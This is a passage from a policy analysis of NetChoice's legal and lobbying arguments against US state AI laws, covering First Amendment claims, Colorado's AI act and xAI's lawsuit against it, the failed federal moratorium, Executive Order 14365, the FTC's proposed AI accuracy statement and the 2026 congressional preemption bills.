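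Hedger bases his argument on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on the Florida and Texas social media laws. He takes it to mean that editorial choices stay constitutionally protected when a company makes them with new technology. He concludes that a state cannot tell an AI company what its chatbot may say, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print or a social media company what to host. Any such rule would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. He adds that officials would have to decide what is "factually accurate" in conversations about religion or personal values, a point Lilly had already made about California's AB 1064. This is a good objection to the words about accuracy, but Hedger leaves out the words about the user's safety, which are much easier to defend.

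The weakest step in Hedger's argument is extending *Moody* from social media feeds to chatbots. In that case, people at Facebook and YouTube had written rules about which posts they wanted to remove, whereas no employee chooses a chatbot's reply before the user reads it. The majority also said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself when it lets AI decide which posts to remove. Hedger's side has a reasonable answer, because developers train chatbots to follow written guidelines and users have their own right to receive information, but *Moody* did not settle the question.

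None of the court decisions in Hedger's testimony is about a chatbot. A mother who blamed Character.AI's chatbot for her son's suicide brought a case in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling binds no other court, but it went against the position NetChoice now takes.

Hedger also argued that SB 5 would push companies into checking everyone's age. The bill gave companies a defence if they had "reasonably determined" that a user was an adult, but did not explain how to do so. A cautious company might therefore demand identity documents from adults too, some of whom would leave rather than give up their anonymity. Hedger cited injunctions that NetChoice had won against age checks in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, but the Sixth Circuit has since ruled for Ohio. He did not mention that in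 June 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision was about sexual material, so it does not settle what states may require of chatbots, but it does mean that age checks are not always unconstitutional.

NetChoice also uses the First Amendment against laws that make companies publish information. In his letter to Hochul, Hedger cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 appeals court decision against a California law that made websites give opinions on how their services might harm children. He said New York's safety plans would create the same problem. On 6 April, Amy Bos developed the argument in testimony for NetChoice (2026) against Tennessee's SB 2171, which would require large AI developers and chatbot providers to publish safety plans and outside evaluation results. She relied on *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about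 notices California required pregnancy centres to display. In her view, a state may readily require a company to disclose plain facts, but a plan for managing catastrophic risk expresses the company's judgement.

This argument is stronger than the one about chatbot replies, because a court has accepted something close to it. But the California websites had to judge whether other people's content might harm children. A developer that publishes tests of whether its own model can help someone make a weapon is more like a drug company that reports side effects. Public companies also have to describe the risks they face, which takes judgement too.

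Bos urged Tennessee to learn from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but SB 53, which he signed, is a better comparison. The phrases she objects to, about how a company "defines and assesses thresholds" and "institutes internal governance practices", are almost identical to the requirements in SB 53. If she is right, much of SB 53 is unconstitutional too. Her main example, a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees that would have to assess catastrophic risks, is also odd because she does not explain how it would count as a large developer or a large chatbot provider.

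### Are the standards too vague to follow?

Colorado's SB 24-205 is Hedger's main example of a law that depends on officials' opinions. It required developers of "high-risk" AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and put duties on businesses that used such AI. The bill passed in May 2024, before Hedger joined NetChoice, and he appears not to have testified on it. Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to a Senate committee opposing it that April.

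On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the law. The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data to suit the state's views, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Hedger welcomed the suit in a NetChoice statement and accused Colorado of trying to micromanage AI through "vague and amorphous mandates". By July he was calling xAI a NetChoice member.

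He explained the objection in comments to the Federal Trade Commission for NetChoice (2026). He quoted xAI's complaint to point out that Colorado's definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Hedger took this to mean that the state was banning only the discrimination it disliked. He warned that attorneys general with opposite politics could read subjective rules in opposite ways, so that "compliance in one jurisdiction could easily trigger liability in another".

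The exemption is a real problem for Colorado because it allegedly favours some groups over others. The US Justice Department made that equal protection argument when it joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. But the exemption is not vague, because it states fairly clearly which practices the law allows. The rest of the definition covers only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, which ties it to existing discrimination law. Hedger's warning about contradictory duties also needs an example. In his Connecticut testimony, he named AI laws in Colorado, Texas and California and wrote that many of the obligations conflict, but he did not identify two that a company could not meet at once.

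Colorado's leaders gave Hedger better support. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed the law, and that senior Democrats later pressed the legislature to delay it. One was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told senators that the law had "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommended a delay if they could not fix it before the session ended.

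The lawsuit probably sped up the law's replacement but did not start it. A group that Polis had convened the previous autumn had already recommended changes, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On 27 April a magistrate judge halted enforcement until the court could consider xAI's request for an injunction. LawFuel attributes the order to a joint motion, so the judge did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional or whether building a model is speech. The legislature then passed the replacement 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

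The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and record-keeping, gives consumers certain rights, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and does not let individuals sue. Someone will still have to decide when an influence is "material".

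Virginia nearly enacted a similar law in 2025. HB 2094 would have made developers disclose the risks of AI used in important decisions and required deployers to manage those risks. R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, testified against it in January, and NetChoice wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin asking him to veto it. There is no sign that Hedger testified. However, the passage in NetChoice's letter about a "fork in the road" in AI policy reappears almost unchanged in his letter to Hochul. Youngkin vetoed the bill and stressed that Virginia had already taken steps on the state government's own use of AI, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*.

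In Texas, NetChoice opposed HB 149 partly because the bill's definition of "intent" was unclear and might make companies liable for illegal output that users requested. It also accused legislators of trying to revive the state's fight over political bias in content moderation. However, it accepted the provisions on government abuse of AI and on child sexual abuse material. Governor Greg Abbott signed a version of the bill in June 2025.

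Bos raised a broader set of liability problems in testimony for NetChoice (2026) on 27 May against Illinois's SB 316, another bill on AI companions. She said its definition could cover office software that remembers a user's preferences, which is a sensible reason to redraft it. She also objected that the bill treated a company as knowing a user's age if its marketing data suggested the user was a minor, which she said would lead companies to collect more data to protect themselves. Her strongest criticism was of a clause that leaves existing product liability claims in place, which she said would create "unlimited liability". But people can already bring those claims, so the clause does not create new ones.

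NetChoice is also inconsistent about which standard it wants. In New York, Hedger called phrases such as "reasonable protections" dangerously ambiguous, but in Illinois, Bos praised ordinary injury law because it protects companies that take "reasonable precautions". American courts have applied reasonableness tests to new products for more than a century, and a word that leaves room for judgement can still be clear enough to enforce. The uncertainty is worse when fines are large and no regulator has explained what counts as reasonable, so official guidance or a safe harbour would address much of the complaint.

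Hedger supports an open-ended standard when it limits the government. On 29 January, Hedger (2026) backed a state bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*. The bill would allow restrictions on private computing only if they were "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Under the bill, such interests include preventing fraud, protecting minors from harmful deepfakes and keeping AI-controlled infrastructure safe. Judges would have to decide case by case which AI rules were necessary, so companies still could not be sure in advance which rules would survive.

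## How do they want Washington to override state AI laws, and how far has that got?

NetChoice wants Congress to pass a statute that expressly overrides state AI laws, but Congress has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium that NetChoice supported. President Trump then tried to limit state AI regulation with an executive order, which Hedger welcomed. Hedger later told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that its part of the president's plan could not override state law. By December 2026 the House bill closest to what the industry wants was turning into a set of minimum federal standards, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

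### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI regulation to that year's budget bill. Under the text quoted in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), no state could for ten years "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

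A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents could not filibuster it. But every provision has to affect federal spending or revenue, which a plain ban on state laws does not obviously do. The Senate version tied the ban to a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme. States that took new money from the programme would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, ruled in June that this version complied.

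NetChoice backed the moratorium in both chambers. Zach Lilly praised the House committee in NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*. After the parliamentarian's ruling, Amy Bos urged senators to keep "this big, beautiful provision" in NetChoice's *Senate*. Neither release quotes Hedger. Bos said a "temporary pause" would give Congress room to write national rules, though ten years is a long pause in a field where OpenAI did not exist ten years earlier.

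The moratorium did not require Congress to pass a federal standard while it was in force. Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, objected that states would lose their laws and get no federal standard in return. Twenty states, for example, had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Hester and Marcus also said the moratorium would undo all state privacy legislation. That claim is too broad, because the text covered AI and automated decisions, not every use of personal data.

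They thought it probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. This argument is only partly convincing, because Congress may regulate interstate commerce and most AI services cross state lines. However, the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress must preempt state law by regulating private parties, not by giving orders to state legislatures, so a ban on state enforcement with no rule for companies was open to challenge. Supporters could reply that the ban gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, much as Congress freed airlines from state price controls in 1978.

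Some conservatives disliked the moratorium as much as Democrats did. Annie Chestnut Tutor, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that it would hurt children. Tutor (2025) counted 38 states that had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. The other 12 would have risked their broadband money by doing the same, and all 50 might have had to stop enforcing such laws. She also thought the term "automated decision systems" was broad enough to cover laws on age checks and social media feeds.

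Tutor's best point is that California, with a budget of about $325 billion, could have given up the broadband money and kept regulating AI, while a small state with a $4 billion budget could not. NetChoice has fought California's AI bills harder than almost any others, so the Senate version would have put the least pressure on the state NetChoice was most worried about.

Republican Senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried to save the moratorium with a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies". The Center for Democracy and Technology,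 a digital rights group, warned that courts would have to decide which state laws burdened AI, which could produce a new patchwork.

Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after making it. She said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it. The count overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the opposition was broad, and included unions, faith groups, state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors.

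Cantwell's charge of a giveaway fits this moratorium well. Google and Meta, both NetChoice members, were among the companies asking Washington to rein in state laws, and the moratorium would have imposed no duties on them in exchange. The charge is weaker against a bill that replaces state rules with federal duties.

A bipartisan group of state legislators also defended the states as testing grounds for policy, telling Andrews that state innovation is "often the spark" for federal leadership. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer give a reasonable free-market answer in R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). They argue that companies cannot build fifty versions of one model, so a strict rule in California can become the rule everywhere, making the other 49 states part of California's experiment whether they like it or not. This is true of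 rules on how companies train models, but much less true of rules on how an employer in Denver uses hiring software.

### An executive order instead of a statute

NetChoice kept asking Congress for a pause. In an unsigned post in late 2025, it said states should still be able to protect consumers and children from abuses of AI. This partly answers Tutor's objection, but it is unclear which laws the exception would cover, since the sponsors of most state AI bills say they are protecting consumers or children. In the post, NetChoice warned that states had introduced over 1,100 AI bills in 2025, but it did not say how long the pause should last. CCIA, the trade association that also fought New Hampshire's chatbot bill, counted 1,134 bills and found that only 131 had become law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

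Supporters also tried to add the moratorium to a defence bill. Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's chair under President Biden, writes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that this attempt made even less progress than the first (Moriarty, 2026).

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave federal officials four jobs:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
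- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when federal law preempts state laws that make AI models change their "truthful outputs".
- The White House was to recommend a preemption law to Congress.

The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband money, which restored some of the pressure the Senate had just rejected.

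Hedger applauded the order in NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*. He called the federal government "the appropriate regulator to govern interstate commerce like AI tools". But the Constitution gives the power over interstate commerce to Congress, not to the president, and states may regulate many products that cross their borders until Congress stops them. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's animal-welfare rules for pork, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. The release also said the order "would preempt" burdensome state rules, but the order could not do that by itself.

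The order has had little visible effect on the states. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but its case was not based on preemption. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, the bill Hedger had testified against, although CCIA had asked him on 7 May to veto it.

The White House sent Congress its recommendations on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, Hedger called the framework "a positive step forward" and credited light regulation for the success of the internet. His one serious reservation was about its proposals on age assurance, or ways for a website to establish how old its users are. He warned against laws that would make people show identity documents and said NetChoice's cases in Arkansas, California and Ohio should guide Congress,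 though a court has since ruled against NetChoice in the Ohio case.

### Why Hedger told the FTC its plan would not work

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The FTC argues that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate, objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. If a state law makes the company do this, the FTC argues, the state is requiring deception, and federal law impliedly preempts the state law "to the extent it conflicts". The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI law as an example.

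The FTC's proposed policy statement does not treat ordinary errors as deception, and it lets companies avoid trouble by clearly telling users what they have done, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

Hedger replied for NetChoice on 31 July. He praised the president's aim and the FTC's reminder that existing law covers deceptive uses of AI, but disputed the claim about preemption. He argued that only actual law can displace state law, and that a policy statement merely describes how an agency plans to use its powers. It does not bind courts, companies or even the FTC. Section 5 contains nothing about preempting states. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency on how far its powers reach. If a state attorney general sued a company that had relied on the statement,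 the company would have no defence.

He is almost certainly right. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Altria v. Good* (2008), which Hedger does not cite. Smokers in Maine had sued under state law over the advertising of "light" cigarettes. The court held that the FTC's actions on cigarette advertising did not preempt their claim, according to FindLaw's summary. The law firm BCLP writes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (BCLP, 2026) that a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance from an agency".

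Moriarty, who has little sympathy for the industry's campaign, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. A company can obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it does, so the two laws do not contradict each other. The FTC can then argue only that state law obstructs Congress's purposes, a doctrine that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

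This also weakens Hedger's warning that companies could face federal scrutiny for conduct that a state requires, and state liability if they stop. Clear disclosure would let many of them avoid both.

#### Who should have to tell the customer?

The executive order spoke of AI models, but the FTC's draft speaks of "AI companies". Hedger objects that this covers both developers and deployers. He gives the example of a start-up that builds a customer service assistant on another company's model. The start-up writes the instructions, designs the screen and does the marketing, while the developer may never learn that the product exists. He asks the FTC to say that:

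- the company that puts a product in front of the public owes the public any disclosure;
- developers can meet their side of this with the technical documents they already publish for business customers;
- no company is liable for a partner's choices that it did not know about and could not control;
- regulators should judge whether a claim is misleading by the audience it was meant for, which for many developers is a business and not the public.

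The first request makes sense, because a developer cannot put a notice on a screen it does not control. But together the four requests could leave a gap in liability. Suppose a developer trains a model to favour certain products and leaves this out of its documents. The start-up would not be liable, because it did not know. The developer could say that it had dealt only with a business. The customer who got the biased advice might have no one to hold liable. Hedger's rules would need to require developers to tell deployers about such steering.

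#### Are safety measures deceptive?

Hedger points out that under the FTC's approach, a company that trains its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack might have to disclose this because it shaped the output on purpose, yet the FTC would generally leave the company alone if the model gave a wrong answer by accident. He asks for a general safe harbour for good-faith measures against harm, which would widen the draft's existing exception for cybersecurity.

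This is probably his most useful suggestion, and it would help companies that take safety seriously. But it needs a limit, because a company that slants its answers on a political question could say in good faith that it was preventing harm. Hedger's examples (child exploitation, dangerous materials and cyberattacks) are narrower, and a safe harbour that listed such cases would be easier to apply than one that depended on motive.

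On accuracy, he argues that there is one right answer to which atoms form a water molecule, but not to how the universe began. He wants the FTC to act only where a product claims to give facts and a reasonable customer would rely on them. He adds that the First Amendment protects editorial choices from the FTC as well as from the states, and warns the FTC against becoming a "51st jurisdiction". He deserves some credit for consistency, since he was telling a friendly administration what he had told Connecticut.

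#### What about companies that obey state law?

Hedger also wants a safe harbour for companies that change their outputs because a state law requires it, as long as they tell users. He reasons that obeying the law cannot mislead people, because they expect companies to do so. He would like the government to publish lists of state laws it thinks conflict with federal law, and to promise not to punish past conduct.

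Hedger does not mention that this safe harbour would defeat the FTC's case for preemption. The FTC says state law must give way because it forces companies to deceive people. If openly complying with a state law is not deceptive, that conflict disappears and the state law stands. Companies would be protected from the FTC but still fully exposed to state enforcement.

Hedger therefore wants the FTC to use Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, which lets it report to Congress and recommend legislation. The report would identify conflicting state requirements, record what they cost developers and propose a federal standard with an express preemption clause. A list of real conflicts would be valuable, especially since he has not supplied one. But although he describes the FTC's advice as nonpartisan, the agency no longer has any commissioners from the opposition party, and its report on a policy the president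 has already chosen would persuade few Democrats.

R Street agrees with Hedger that the patchwork is a problem for Congress to solve, and says the FTC's proposal risks opening "a real Pandora's Box" of government control over speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further and asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, as Noble and Tsukayama (2026) explain in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. Hedger asked only for changes, conceding that the final version "will not be a silver bullet" but noting that the president had explicitly instructed the FTC to produce a statement. The FTC had apparently not issued the final version by early December.

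### What Congress has offered in 2026

The bills of 2026 offered the states' defenders more than the moratorium had. On 4 June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This partly answered the complaint that Congress would block state laws without regulating AI itself. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

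The following week, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was negotiating a different deal with senators. States would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and in return Congress would pass a federal age verification rule, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and the Kids Online Safety Act. Blackburn was leading the work on the text. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because she had said in 2025 that Congress had to pass the Kids Online Safety Act before it could block state laws.

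The bargain would give NetChoice the preemption it has wanted since 2025, but possibly with a national version of the age checks it has spent years fighting in the states. Hedger's March warning about identity documents applies to such a deal. NetChoice could challenge a federal age check in court, as it does with state ones. If it won, it might keep the preemption without the age checks, unless Congress wrote the law so that striking down the age checks also ended the preemption.

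Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers of the very largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York already had laws on transparency and incident reporting, which supports the idea of states as testing grounds.

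In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people, known as a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. NetChoice has attacked state requirements for "reasonable care" as too vague. A federal law like this would give NetChoice a single set of rules, but a stricter set than most states have passed. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but that legislation might take time.

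The industry's position has weakened since then. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, but she has not released the full text. The revision changes the bill's preemption clause so that it sets a minimum standard, which states can exceed. Democrats also won the House in the November elections, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.
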